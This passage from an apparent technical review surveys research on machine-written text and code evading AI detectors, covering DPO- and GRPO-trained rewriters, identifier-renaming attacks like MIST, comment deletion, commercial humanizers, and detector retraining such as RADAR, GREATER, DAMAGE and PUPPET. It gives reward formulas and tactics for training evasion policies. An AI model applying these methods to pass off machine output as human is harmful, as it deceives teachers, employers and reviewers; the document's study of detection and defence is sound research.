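Training with DPO against Fast-DetectGPT gave much less protection than the style-imitating rewriter. In the 2025 Reddit experiments, five documents were enough to detect the DPO model's output, while the rewriter's output stayed hard to detect up to about 50. The DPO model evaded Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars but not the two detectors based on token rank, so transfer was incomplete even among detectors that use token probabilities. Rivera Soto and colleagues also used a measure called AURA to summarise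 the overlap between human and machine scores across sets of 1 to 200 documents, with higher values better for the attacker. Their rewriter averaged 0.61, plain paraphrasing 0.29 and the DPO model 0.23, about the same as unaltered text at 0.24.

A detector can treat the paragraphs of one long essay as several samples. When the attacker rewrote whole essays in one pass, the best detector scored 0.79 with one paragraph and 1.00 with three. Rewriting each paragraph separately lowered those scores to 0.53 and 0.67, and the detector reached only 0.74 with five paragraphs. The rewriter had been trained on short comments, so it worked better on short pieces.

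These figures favour the defender in two ways. They are for whichever detector did best, and no real defender can choose a detector after seeing the results. Also, the data for the Reddit, Amazon and blog tests contain only one human text per author, so a "set" of ten human documents mixes ten people. Averaging over ten people cancels out individual quirks that would remain in an average over ten documents by one person.

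The number of people behind each human set can greatly change how many machine sets a detector catches, as an invented example shows. Suppose that human scores have a mean of 0 and machine scores a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector catches 9% of single machine texts. With 25 texts per set, it catches 99.6% of machine sets if each human set mixes texts from 25 people. If each human set instead comes from one person, and stable differences between people account for a quarter of the variance in human scores, it catches only about 12% of machine sets. The threshold has to be higher in this case to avoid flagging people who always write in a machine-like way.

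A defender can reduce this problem by comparing new documents with the same person's earlier writing, if any is available. Someone who opens a new account every few posts leaves no earlier writing to compare and too few documents to average.

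## Code trained or edited to pass as human

Detectors of machine-written code, like text detectors, look for differences between what people and models write, but a programming language leaves less room for such differences. Unlike an essay, a rewritten program can be run to see whether it still works.

### What a detector can use in code

Much of a program is there because the language requires it. After `for (int i = 0; i < n; i`, a Java programmer and a language model will both nearly always write `++`. Such a token has a probability close to 1, so it adds almost nothing to the scores that zero-shot detectors compute. If four in five tokens were this predictable, only about 20 tokens in a 100-token function would be useful for detection.

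Many short routines also have only a few sensible forms. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a getter, a function that just returns a stored value, which may look nearly the same whoever writes it. The human and machine versions of such a function overlap almost completely, so by the total variation bound no detector can reliably separate them.

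Most of the remaining freedom is in things that don't affect what the program does, such as comments, names and blank lines. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 733 measurements of code and found that variable-name length and comment density were consistently strong signals. Their neural detectors also reacted to long explanatory comments, runs of blank lines and extra spaces.

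A detector can also use a program's syntax tree, which a parser builds from the code. A loop, for example, becomes a node with its condition and body as branches. The tree's depth and the number of nodes of each type are possible features, but structure alone helped little in the Droid experiments. A network that processed the trees had a weighted F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) of 0.77 when given the text at each node, 0.50 when given only the type of each node, and 0.60 when given only the tree's shape.

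Surface cues also mislead detectors. One of the Droid detectors labelled a human-written program as machine-written, apparently because it contained the template comment "Your code here". It also labelled a machine-written file as human-written, apparently because of the file's licence notice.

Many programs have both human and model authors. A developer may ask a model to finish a half-written file, fill a gap in the middle or rewrite the whole file. Orel and colleagues treated such code as a separate class, and their detectors tended to do worse on it when it kept more of the human code.

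### Text detectors on code

A text detector's threshold and training data come from prose, so they may not suit code. In the Droid tests, Fast-DetectGPT had an average weighted F1 of 0.68 at telling human code from machine code, and GPTZero had 0.57. Two older detectors built for code did worse, with 0.54 for CoDet-M4 and 0.41 for GPTSniffer, because their training code came from too narrow a range of models and programs.

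Rahman and colleagues tested GPTZero on Python code from four models. It caught 15–64% of the machine code, depending on the model and whether the samples were functions or classes (which group several functions with their data). Simple classifiers trained separately for each of the eight combinations of model and sample type caught 61–87%, but GPTZero had the higher AUROC in four of them. GPTZero's scores often ranked the code reasonably well, but at its threshold it missed most of the machine code.

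### Droid's evasive code

Droid is a collection of 1.06 million code samples in seven languages, with machine-generated code from 43 models. The human code comes from public repositories, programming contests and research projects. To get machine-generated code for the same kinds of task, Orel and colleagues gave models the original contest problems, comments describing a function, or instructions that another model had inferred from human code. They also varied how the models sampled tokens, since the most predictable output is the easiest to detect.

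About 15% of the collection is code made to evade detection. The researchers produced about half of this code by telling models, in various wordings, to write like a human. For the rest, they collected 157,000 pairs, each containing a human and a machine answer to the same prompt, and used DPO to train models to prefer the human one. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families and had up to 9 billion parameters.

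This training did not use a detector. Pedrotti and colleagues used the same design to train models on news articles, and the model that evaded detectors best did not write more like a human by most measures. Orel and colleagues don't report a similar comparison for code.

Droid tested several existing detectors on the evasive code, then retrained three of them on its own data. It also introduced two new detectors, DroidDetect-Base and DroidDetect-Large, whose training data included evasive code. The paper gives recall for each class, so the share of human code wrongly flagged is 100% minus the recall for human code.

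| Detector | Evasive code caught, before retraining | After | Human code flagged, before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 48% | – | 16% | – |
| GPTZero | 10% | – | 47% | – |
| GPTSniffer | 49% | 55% | 35% | 3% |
| M4 | 73% | 67% | 60% | 9% |
| CoDet-M4 | 63% | 51% | 62% | 4% |
| DroidDetect-Base | – | 92% | – | 7% |
| DroidDetect-Large | – | 92% | – | 2% |

GPTZero flagged human code nearly five times as often as evasive code. M4, a general text classifier, had a high detection rate before retraining because it flagged most code of any kind. That rate was only 13 percentage points above its false positive rate. After retraining, the gap was 58 points, even though M4 caught slightly less of the evasive code. CoDet-M4's gap grew from 1 point to 47.

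The results don't establish Orel and colleagues' conclusion that a small amount of evasive training data easily fixes the weakness. Recall on evasive code fell for two of the three retrained detectors, and it is unclear from the paper whether their retraining included the evasive samples. DroidDetect did much better, but it also used a newer network, and there is no version trained without evasive code to compare it with. The amount of evasive data also wasn't small, at about 159,000 samples, or 15% of the collection.

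#### What the recall figures leave out

The recall figures combine the DPO samples with the prompted ones. If the test set has equal numbers of each, Fast-DetectGPT could have reached its 48% by catching none of the DPO code and 96% of the prompted code, or the reverse. On the same assumption, DroidDetect must have caught at least 84% of the DPO code.

The experiment also lacks detection rates for the same models before DPO. Fast-DetectGPT missed 52% of the evasive code, but it may have missed nearly as much of the code those models wrote before DPO. So the experiment shows that many detectors fail on this code, but not how much of the failure is due to training.

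It is also unknown how much of the evasive code works, because Orel and colleagues report no test in which they ran it. They removed samples that would not parse, along with samples that were very short, very long, nearly duplicated or oddly formatted. But code that parses can still be wrong, such as a function that should add two numbers but subtracts them. DPO on human answers rewards resemblance to those answers, whether or not the code is correct.

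### New languages and new kinds of program

DroidDetect's high scores depend on broad training data. A version trained only on contest solutions had a weighted F1 of 0.98 on other contest solutions and 0.50 on general-purpose code. Contest programs are short and self-contained, with few comments, so a detector trained only on them can come to rely on features of the genre that don't indicate whether a human or a model wrote the code.

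In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) extended Droid to two million samples and 77 models, and tested this problem more widely. They trained detectors on contest code in three languages. The detectors' average macro F1 was 0.63 on the same kind of code, 0.42 on contest code in new languages, and 0.20 on research and general-purpose code in the training languages. Random guessing scored 0.46 on the whole test set, so the detectors did worse than chance on unfamiliar kinds of program.

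In another AICD Bench test, detectors sorted code into human, machine, mixed and evasive classes. The best detector labelled 72% of the evasive code correctly and mistook only 7% of it for human code. But it also put 23% of the human code in one of the other three classes, so a school that acted on every label except "human" would accuse many honest programmers.

The same research group based a public competition, SemEval-2026 Task 13, on Droid. The call for participation (ACL's *SemEval-2026 Task 13*) cites concerns about academic integrity, hiring and software security. For the human-or-machine task, about 457,000 of the 500,000 training samples were in Python, according to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), while the test added five new languages and new kinds of program.

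Scores again fell on unfamiliar code. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report a macro F1 of 0.993 on validation data and 0.845 on test data. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, used a detector that gave far too much human code a high probability of being machine-written. It scored 0.48 at the usual threshold of 0.5, about the same as guessing. Flagging only code with a probability of 1.0 raised the score to 0.70 and put their submission tenth of 81.

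The competition also had a four-class task that included evasive code. Skurla and colleagues came fifth of 32 with a macro F1 of 0.69, against 0.48 for the organisers' baseline. Macro F1 averages all four classes, so their score doesn't show how much of the evasive code they detected, or how much of the DPO code within it.

### Deleting the comments

If comments are a strong signal, deleting them is the obvious attack. Rahman and colleagues tested this on classifiers that use measurements such as number of statements, nesting depth and the ratio of comments to code. They had four models write Python functions and classes to match human ones, and trained a separate classifier for each of the eight combinations of model and code type. The latest version of the study includes Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

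To simulate deleting comments, they set the three comment measurements of every machine sample to zero rather than editing the code, reasoning that deletion would change no other measurements. They left the human samples unchanged and didn't retrain the classifiers.

| Model | Unit | AUROC before | AUROC without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Function | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | Class | 0.887 | 0.903 |
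| Claude 3 Haiku | Function | 0.681 | 0.985 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Class | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Function | 0.714 | 0.994 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Class | 0.806 | 0.788 |
| GPT-OSS | Function | 0.795 | 0.850 |
| GPT-OSS | Class | 0.808 | 0.490 |

Deleting comments helped code evade detection in one case out of eight, and in two others it made the code far easier to detect. The results differed because the models comment differently. GPT-OSS puts more comments in its classes than people do, so the classifier had learned to treat many comments as a sign of machine-written code. Deleting them made the code look human, and the share of machine-written classes it caught fell from 75% to 31%. For functions written by the two Claude models, the classifiers had learned to treat few comments as a sign of machine-written code, so deleting comments moved the functions further from the human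 range.

The effect was small in the remaining cases, usually because the classifier relied on several other features. For instance, the classifier for Claude Haiku 4.5's classes depended mainly on blank lines.

Rahman and colleagues describe seven of the eight classifiers as unaffected or improved, but this shows robustness only to one fixed edit, deleting comments. Where that edit raises the score, an attacker who can query the detector would soon notice and add comments instead. A trained policy would learn from the reward whether to add or delete comments for each detector.

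Even without an attack, the classifiers' AUROC fell by an average of 26 percentage points on code from repositories created after 2024, and it fell to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 4.5's functions. Rahman and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because the way models write code has changed over time, because the models had memorised some of the older human code, or because the new samples differ in length and complexity.

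### Renaming and restructuring

Before language models wrote much code, researchers had already fooled authorship classifiers by editing programs without changing their behaviour. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) describes an automatic search through equivalent versions of a program for one that a classifier attributes to the wrong programmer. The search succeeded in most cases when tested on code from 204 programmers.

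Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the detector CodeGPTSensor in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*. In one example, changing a `for` loop to a `while` loop changed the detector's verdict from machine-written, with 99.99% confidence, to human-written, with 99.90% confidence. In another, renaming the variable `j` to `n` was enough to change the verdict.

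Their attack, MIST, first works out which names matter to the detector. It masks each name in turn and measures how much the detector's confidence in the correct label $y$ falls:

$$\mathrm{IS}_i = M(x)[y] - M(x_i^{*})[y].$$

Here $M(x)[y]$ is the confidence for the original code and $M(x_i^{*})[y]$ the confidence with name $i$ masked. MIST is most likely to replace names with a large $\mathrm{IS}_i$, and a code model generates substitutes that fit the context. MIST also makes structural edits, such as writing `x = x + y` for `x += y` or storing a constant in a variable before using it. To disguise machine-generated code, it applies each structural edit about as often as the resulting form occurs in human code.

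The search keeps a population of edited versions, combines their new names and edits them again. It favors versions that lower the detector's confidence while using similar names and changing few characters.

MIST changed CodeGPTSensor's correct labels 54% of the time in Java and 60% in Python, with an average of 50–60 queries per successful attack. MOAA, an earlier method that only renames variables, changed 50% and 54%, so MIST's structural edits added a little. Against GPTSniffer on Java, MOAA did better than MIST, with 60% to 48%.

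#### Retraining on the edited code

Yin and colleagues then created CodeGPTSensor+ by retraining the detector on a mixture of 70% original and 30% edited samples. Accuracy on edited code rose from 0.325 to 0.944 in Java and from 0.260 to 0.969 in Python, while accuracy on unedited code hardly changed.

These accuracies reflect both machine-written code classified as human and human code classified as machine-written, because MIST also attacks human code to make it look machine-written. The last row below gives the approximate false positive rate, derived from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall.

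| Edited code | Java, before | Java, after | Python, before | Python, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine code caught | 6.5% | 97.4% | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Human code flagged | 4% | 13% | nearly 100% | 4% |

In Java, the original detector missed almost all of the edited machine code, and retraining fixed that but caused more false alarms. In Python, the original detector still caught 69% of the edited machine code, and its accuracy was low mainly because it also flagged nearly all of the edited human code. Most of the improvement in Python therefore came from fewer false alarms on edited human code, though few honest programmers would search for edits that get their code flagged.

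The retrained detector may also do worse in practice than in these tests. In their comparison of attacks, Yin and colleagues tested retrained detectors on edits that had fooled the old ones, whereas a real attacker would search again for edits that fool the new detector. They also found that detectors trained on edits from two simpler attacks did poorly against MIST and MOAA. All the machine-written code came from the April 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which was much easier to detect than the newer models in Rahman and colleagues' tests.

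Yin and colleagues say that their edits guarantee unchanged behaviour, but they didn't check this by running the programs, and some of the rules have exceptions. In Python, `a += [1]` changes a list that other parts of the program may share, while `a = a + [1]` makes a new list and leaves the old one unchanged. In Java, `b += 1` works when `b` is a `byte`, but `b = b + 1` won't compile without a cast. All of these statements parse, so a filter like Droid's would accept them.

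### Tests as an exact constraint

An attacker can catch such errors by running the code. For prose, DEPO's constraint on meaning was a minimum BERTScore, which is only a rough guide. For a program $y$, the constraint can be a set of $K$ tests, each with an input $u_k$ and the correct output $v_k$:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[1 - P_{\text{detector}}(y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad y(u_k) = v_k \ \text{ for } k = 1,\dots,K.$$

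Each test has a definite answer, so no similarity model is needed to judge the result. The constraint also applies to each program separately, whereas DEPO's applies only to an average. When rewriting an existing program, the attacker can easily get the correct outputs by running the original on as many inputs as they like and recording the results.

Reinforcement learning can enforce the constraint by giving a reward of zero to any program that fails a test. Suppose four rewrites have AI-probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, as in the earlier GRPO example, and the last one fails a test. The rewards are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0, and the advantages are −0.65, 0.22, 1.53 and −1.09. The rewrite that evades the detector best now has the lowest advantage. In the DEPO example, the rewrite that had lost the most meaning still had an advantage of 0.49.

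*SWaRL* (2026) uses GRPO to make a model's code easier for a matching detector to recognise. The reward rises with the detector's score and with the results of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's behaviour. No comparable study appears to have used PPO or GRPO to make code harder to detect, so the evidence on trained evasion for code comes from DPO, mainly from Droid, which did not test whether the code worked.

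#### What tests miss

Tests verify code only on the inputs they cover. For example, a function that should return the largest number in a list but instead returns the last one passes a test on the list 1, 2, 3. A policy trained to evade a detector could drop the handling of rare cases that no test covers, just as a policy that rewrites prose can drop details that its similarity score doesn't reflect.

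*Code-A1* (2026) trains one model to write correct code and addresses this weakness by training a second model to write the tests. The second model sees each candidate program and earns a reward for valid tests that the program fails. A reference solution determines which tests are valid, and the system keeps past failures for later rounds. This makes gaps in the tests harder to exploit, but for most programs, no finite set of tests can cover every input. Ordinary output tests also don't measure whether code is secure or easy to maintain.

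A strict test suite would probably reduce an attacker's evasion less than a strict similarity limit does. A high minimum BERTScore nearly eliminated DEPO's evasion because it also restricted the wording. A policy could pass every test while changing comments, blank lines and the names of local variables, which are among the features that code detectors rely on most.

Before scoring a program, defenders can delete its comments, standardise its names and apply a fixed format without changing what it does. An attacker then gains nothing from editing those features, but the detector has less information to use. The resulting loss in performance can be small. Rahman and colleagues cite a classifier by Idialu and colleagues whose AUROC was 0.91 with all features and 0.89 without easily manipulated ones such as blank lines.

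## Training detectors on evasive text

An operator who can obtain evasive text can add it to the detector's training data. Results for code were uneven. Droid retrained three detectors, and two of them caught less of the evasive code than before. For prose, researchers have tried the idea since 2023, first with text from a paraphraser built for the purpose and later with text from commercial humanizers.

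### RADAR: a paraphraser and a detector in one loop

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, trained a paraphraser and a detector against each other. They started from 160,000 human web documents. A language model that stayed fixed throughout read the first 30 tokens of each document and wrote its own continuation, so every human text $x_h$ had a machine counterpart $x_m$. Training then repeated four steps:

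1. The paraphraser rewrites the machine text $x_m$ as $x_p$.
2. The detector computes $D(x_p)$, the probability that the paraphrase is human. This is the paraphraser's reward.
3. PPO updates the paraphraser.
4. The detector trains on the human text, the machine text and the paraphrase.

The paraphraser's loss is

$$L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)\,A(x_p)\Big] - \gamma S,$$

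where $\rho$ is the paraphrase's probability under the current paraphraser divided by its probability under the one that wrote it. There is no value network. The advantage $A$ is the reward after normalisation over all the paraphrases in the batch, much as in GRPO, except that GRPO compares rewrites of the same text. $S$ measures the variety of the paraphraser's output, and the loss has no KL penalty and no term for meaning. As printed, the formula also takes the minimum before multiplying by the advantage. Standard PPO multiplies first, which limits how far one batch can push down the probability of a bad paraphrase.

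The detector's loss has one term for each kind of text:

$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x_h)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(x_m))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(x_p))\big].$$

There are two machine texts for every human one, so Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 to give both classes equal weight. Suppose the detector gives the human text a "human" probability of 0.9, the machine text 0.2 and the paraphrase 0.7. The three weighted loss terms are then 0.11, 0.11 and 0.60. The paraphrase accounts for almost three quarters of the loss, so the update mostly trains the detector to catch machine texts that it rates as likely human.

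Hu and colleagues took the idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce realistic images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. GAN training is meant to produce a good generator, and ideally ends when the discriminator can only guess. Because RADAR is meant to produce a good detector instead, Hu and colleagues kept the version with the highest AUROC on validation texts. Nicks and colleagues compare their attack to a single round of a GAN in which only the generator learns.

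Hu and colleagues tested the method on text from eight open models, including LLaMA and Vicuna. These are average AUROCs over four kinds of writing:

| Detector | Unaltered machine text | Paraphrased by RADAR's paraphraser | Paraphrased by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI) | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
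| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |

The GPT-3.5 column matters most, because RADAR's training did not include that paraphraser and no other detector scored close to it. RADAR's lead in the middle column is smaller than it looks, because DetectGPT's 0.159 is an overshoot and reversing the sign of its scores would give 0.841. RADAR also detected its own paraphraser's text more easily than unaltered machine text, so the paraphraser failed to help text evade RADAR and may have left traces that made it easier to recognise.

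On unaltered text, RADAR did worse than log rank, a much simpler method, which Hu and colleagues describe as a trade-off for this gain. For one of the eight models, they found that raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.6 improved AUROC on both unaltered text (0.906 to 0.937) and GPT-3.5's paraphrases (0.892 to 0.920). They didn't report detection rates at a low false positive rate.

RADAR now matters more for its method than as a detector. When a rival company tested it on student essays in 2025, it wrongly flagged 52% of the human essays at its default threshold. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, it caught 3% of the machine essays, while random flagging would have caught about 5%. RADAR did better in other tests. Saito and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on answers, summaries and essays by Llama 3, and of the detectors Pedrotti and colleagues tested, RADAR held up best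 against their DPO-trained Llama. But when the DEPO researchers trained a policy against RADAR itself, 95% of the policy's rewrites evaded it.

### GREATER: training on targeted word changes

A detector trained on one kind of attack often stays weak against others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, tried to fix this with GREATER, a detector trained alongside an adversary that replaces individual words instead of paraphrasing. The adversary estimates which words most affect the detector's output, replaces them one at a time until the label changes, and then undoes any replacements that weren't needed. The edited texts lie just past the detector's decision boundary.

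The adversary and the detector learn in the same training step. The adversary's loss combines two parts:

$$L_A = \lambda L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{imp}}.$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ falls when the detector mislabels the edited text. $L_{\text{imp}}$ falls when the adversary's estimates of word importance match the gradients of an open substitute model, since the adversary can see only the detector's outputs. The detector's loss counts the original text $X_i$ and the edited version $\tilde{X}_i$ equally, both with the correct label $c_i$:

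$$L_D = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\log P(c_i\mid X_i) + \log P(c_i\mid \tilde{X}_i)\Big].$$

The adversary's edits are easy to detect early in training and become harder to detect as it improves. The table shows the share of machine texts that got past each detector after different attacks.

| Detector's extra training | Mixed small edits | Paraphrasing | GREATER's adversary | Average over all attacks |
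|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 71% | 97% | 45% |
| Edited texts | 5% | 55% | 87% | 38% |
| Paraphrased texts | 32% | 6% | 84% | 36% |
| RADAR | 19% | 2% | 71% | 19% |
| GREATER | 9% | 3% | 46% | 6% |

Training a detector on edited text hardly helped it against paraphrasing, and vice versa. GREATER did well against both, although its adversary only replaces words.

GREATER's lead over OUTFOX, the best earlier defence, is larger than the 0.67 percentage points reported in the GREATER abstract. OUTFOX was tested only on the simpler attacks, but GREATER's average also includes attacks that search for weaknesses. On the simpler attacks alone, 1.8% of texts got past GREATER and 6.2% got past OUTFOX.

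The detector did less well against GREATER's own adversary, which it had trained against. When that adversary searched again after training, 46% of its texts still passed, though each success took about 190 queries, up from 63. The other five search-based attacks were weaker, and their success rates averaged under 6%.

The main comparison also lacks false positive rates, so a detector that labelled everything machine-made would get a perfect score of 0%. The attacks change words, translate, paraphrase or alter the prompt, so the results don't show how well GREATER would work against a policy trained with PPO, DPO or GRPO.

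Retraining can also target the language model inside a zero-shot detector. In *HLPD*, Dai, Jiang and Deng (2025) used a variant of DPO to train such a model to assign higher probability to human texts than to GPT-3.5's revisions of them. They tested the detector on revisions by newer models under 750 elaborate prompts, which included requests to sound human. Its average AUROC was 25% higher than GPTZero's in relative terms. They also used the trained model to attack GPTZero, since a model that assigns higher probability to human writing can guide a rewriter as well as a detector.

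### DAMAGE: training on commercial humanizers

*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) studies the tools that students actually use. All three authors work at Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, so the results come from a vendor.

They first examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and sorted them into three tiers by writing quality. Some of the worst tools added invented citations, rows of question marks or stray fragments such as "CGSizeMake pp 18-23". GPT-4o judged the rewritten text more fluent than the original 26% of the time for the best tier and 3% for the worst.

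For training, the researchers ran both human and machine documents through the best humanizers and kept the original labels, so a human essay still counted as human after rewriting. They wanted the detector to ignore the changes a humanizer makes, because otherwise it might just learn to recognise humanizers. Humanized text made up only 0.68% of the data, because they used no more than one month's basic subscription to each tool, so they repeated the humanized text 18 times to give it more weight.

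The test used student essays, many by people writing in a second language. These are the results at each detector's default threshold:

| Detector | Machine essays caught | Humanized machine essays caught | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| RADAR | 70.7% | 79.3% | 51.9% |
| Same network, no humanized training data | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
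| DAMAGE | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

Training DAMAGE on humanized text raised detection by 24 percentage points, but it also increased false positives more than twelvefold. When Masrour and colleagues set both detectors' thresholds for 5% false positives, DAMAGE caught 98.3% and the version trained without humanized text caught 95.7%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from flagging more text of every kind, which a lower threshold would have done without retraining. Masrour and colleagues don't report a comparison at 0.3% false positives, which would show whether DAMAGE is also better at the rate a school would want.

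Adding the lower-quality humanizers raised detection of humanized essays to 98.9% and false positives to 6.0%. Including humanized human text improved detection slightly but didn't reduce false positives on ordinary human essays, which were 3.2% without it and 3.5% with it.

DAMAGE also tests its own detector against a GPT-4o model fine-tuned to turn machine essays into texts like the humanized essays the detector had missed. The detector still caught 93.2% of this model's output at its default threshold. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because the model only imitated essays that had already evaded detection. A GRPO policy would have tried its own rewrites against the detector thousands of times. AuthorMist, which was trained that way against other commercial detectors, had success rates above 90%, though with eight tries per text.

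Pangram says on its website that several of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly but flag more human writing as AI-generated, and that it doesn't release them for that reason. Outsiders can't check this claim, but it matches the pattern in the DAMAGE experiment.

### Outside tests of commercial detectors

Vendors choose their own test data and thresholds, so independent tests carry more weight. Jabarian and Imas, two University of Chicago economists who declare no conflicts of interest, compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality and a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including reviews, news, novels and résumés, and had four models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write matching versions.

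On ordinary machine text, Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.997 for every model and genre, GPTZero's ranged from 0.96 to 1.00, and the old RoBERTa detector's was often near or below chance. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of the study, open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text.

They then put machine text through a humanizer, StealthGPT. Pangram still missed very little, while GPTZero and Originality became much less reliable. This supports Pangram's claim that its detector can handle humanizers, but only for one tool, and one that DAMAGE had surveyed. Jabarian and Imas expect such results to go out of date as both sides adapt, and recommend regular public audits like the stress tests regulators run on banks.

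*Detecting the Machine*, a 2026 benchmark, used a small Qwen model to humanize ChatGPT answers in two stages, light and heavy. The light version was easier to detect than the original, apparently because the small model added its own patterns. The heavy version moved scores towards the 0.5 threshold but not clearly into the human range.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on text from newer models. It showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. It didn't run the results through a humanizer.

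| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain machine text missed | Style imitation missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |

The misses were mostly in scientific writing, where each detector missed about a quarter of the imitations. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific texts. Some of the misses were "mixed" verdicts from Pangram and GPTZero, which Epoch AI counted as failures to detect. Counting them as successes would lower Pangram's miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

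Finding no false positives in 495 passages is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more here because the passages came from only 99 authors. All 99 were established writers, so the result is weak evidence of the rate for students or people writing in a second language.

Neither outside test trained a model on the detectors' scores. Five examples in a prompt were enough to get a tenth of the texts past the best detector, so an attacker could achieve higher miss rates than these tests found.

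### Contests against unseen detectors

In most evasion research, the same people choose the attack and the detectors. In the Voight-Kampff task, teams at the ELOQUENT lab submit generated text, and teams at PAN, a series of text forensics contests, submit detectors. The ELOQUENT teams don't see the detectors their text will be tested against.

*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes SHADE, a GRPO-trained model the team entered in the lab. The team didn't know which detectors they would face, so they rebuilt one of the best PAN 2025 entries on a smaller network as a substitute. This substitute had an F1 score of 99% on the PAN 2025 validation data. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 1 minus the substitute's estimated probability that a text was AI-written as the reward.

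Before training, 1 of 66 test texts passed the substitute detector. After training, 65 passed when the system could make up to ten attempts per text and check each one, and 39 (59%) passed with a single attempt. Training all the weights without a KL penalty produced strings of repeated tokens. With a small penalty, the model's texts stayed readable, but their average length fell from 551 words to 374, and they used a narrower vocabulary and repeated more phrases.

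In the contest, SHADE's two entries came sixth and seventh, in the middle of the ranking. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model had learned to exploit their substitute more than to write like a person. They report the organisers' scores but not how many texts each detector missed, so the fall from 98.5% can't be calculated exactly. In the 2025 contest, the strongest approaches were changing characters and translating text into another language and back, neither of which needs training.

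The result suggests that keeping a detector secret gives some protection even when its general type is public. But the protection is limited. SHADE trained against only one substitute detector, whereas StealthRL trained against two and almost completely evaded Binoculars, which it had not trained against.

### Training a model to be easier to detect

A company that releases a language model can also change the model instead of the detector. Saito and colleagues did this with their reversed form of DPO, called PUPPET. The combined score that decides which of a prompt's five answers DPO prefers is, for answer $j$,

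$$S_j = \alpha\, z\big(S_j^{\text{Det}}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, z\big(S_j^{\text{Eval}}\big).$$

$S^{\text{Det}}$ is the detector's estimated probability that the answer is AI-written, $S^{\text{Eval}}$ measures how well the answer does the task, and $z$ puts both scores on the same scale across the five answers. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a poor answer can't easily rank first just because it is easy to detect.

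Saito and colleagues compared PUPPET with five watermarks, of which KGW gave the strongest detection. They measured the quality of answers to questions by overlap with a human answer, and the quality of essays by a grade out of 9 from a language model.

| Model | Questions: caught at 0.1% FPR | Questions: quality | Essays: caught at 0.1% FPR | Essays: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama 3 | 65.0% | 22.9 | 5.0% | 6.77 |
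| With the KGW watermark | 75.8% | 23.5 | 98.5% | 6.75 |
| After PUPPET | 99.5% | 25.8 | 75.5% | 7.19 |

PUPPET did better on questions, while KGW did better at watermarking essays. The detection rates are less precise than they appear, because the essay test had only 200 human texts. A 0.1% false-positive rate allows less than one error in 200, so the threshold only had to exceed the highest human score in the sample. The quality gains may also be inflated, because the test used the same measures PUPPET was trained on.

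The training takes one to two hours on a single GPU. PUPPET's AUROC fell by only 1.2 percentage points after DIPPER paraphrased the text. Saito and colleagues suggest that the model learns patterns of sentence structure and style that remain after paraphrasing, but they didn't verify this.

PUPPET doesn't change the detector, so scores on human text stay the same and false positives don't rise. This is its main advantage over retraining a detector. Its weakness is that it depends on users not modifying the model. Someone who downloads the model can run DPO in the opposite direction, and the robustness tests cover paraphrasing but not further training. A provider would also need to keep its detector private, whereas the one used in these experiments has been public since 2019.

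### Limiting what an attacker can learn

Nicks and colleagues argue that robust detection "may be unsolvable in practical settings", because anyone can repeat their training against each new detector. They discuss three ways to make this harder but test none of them.

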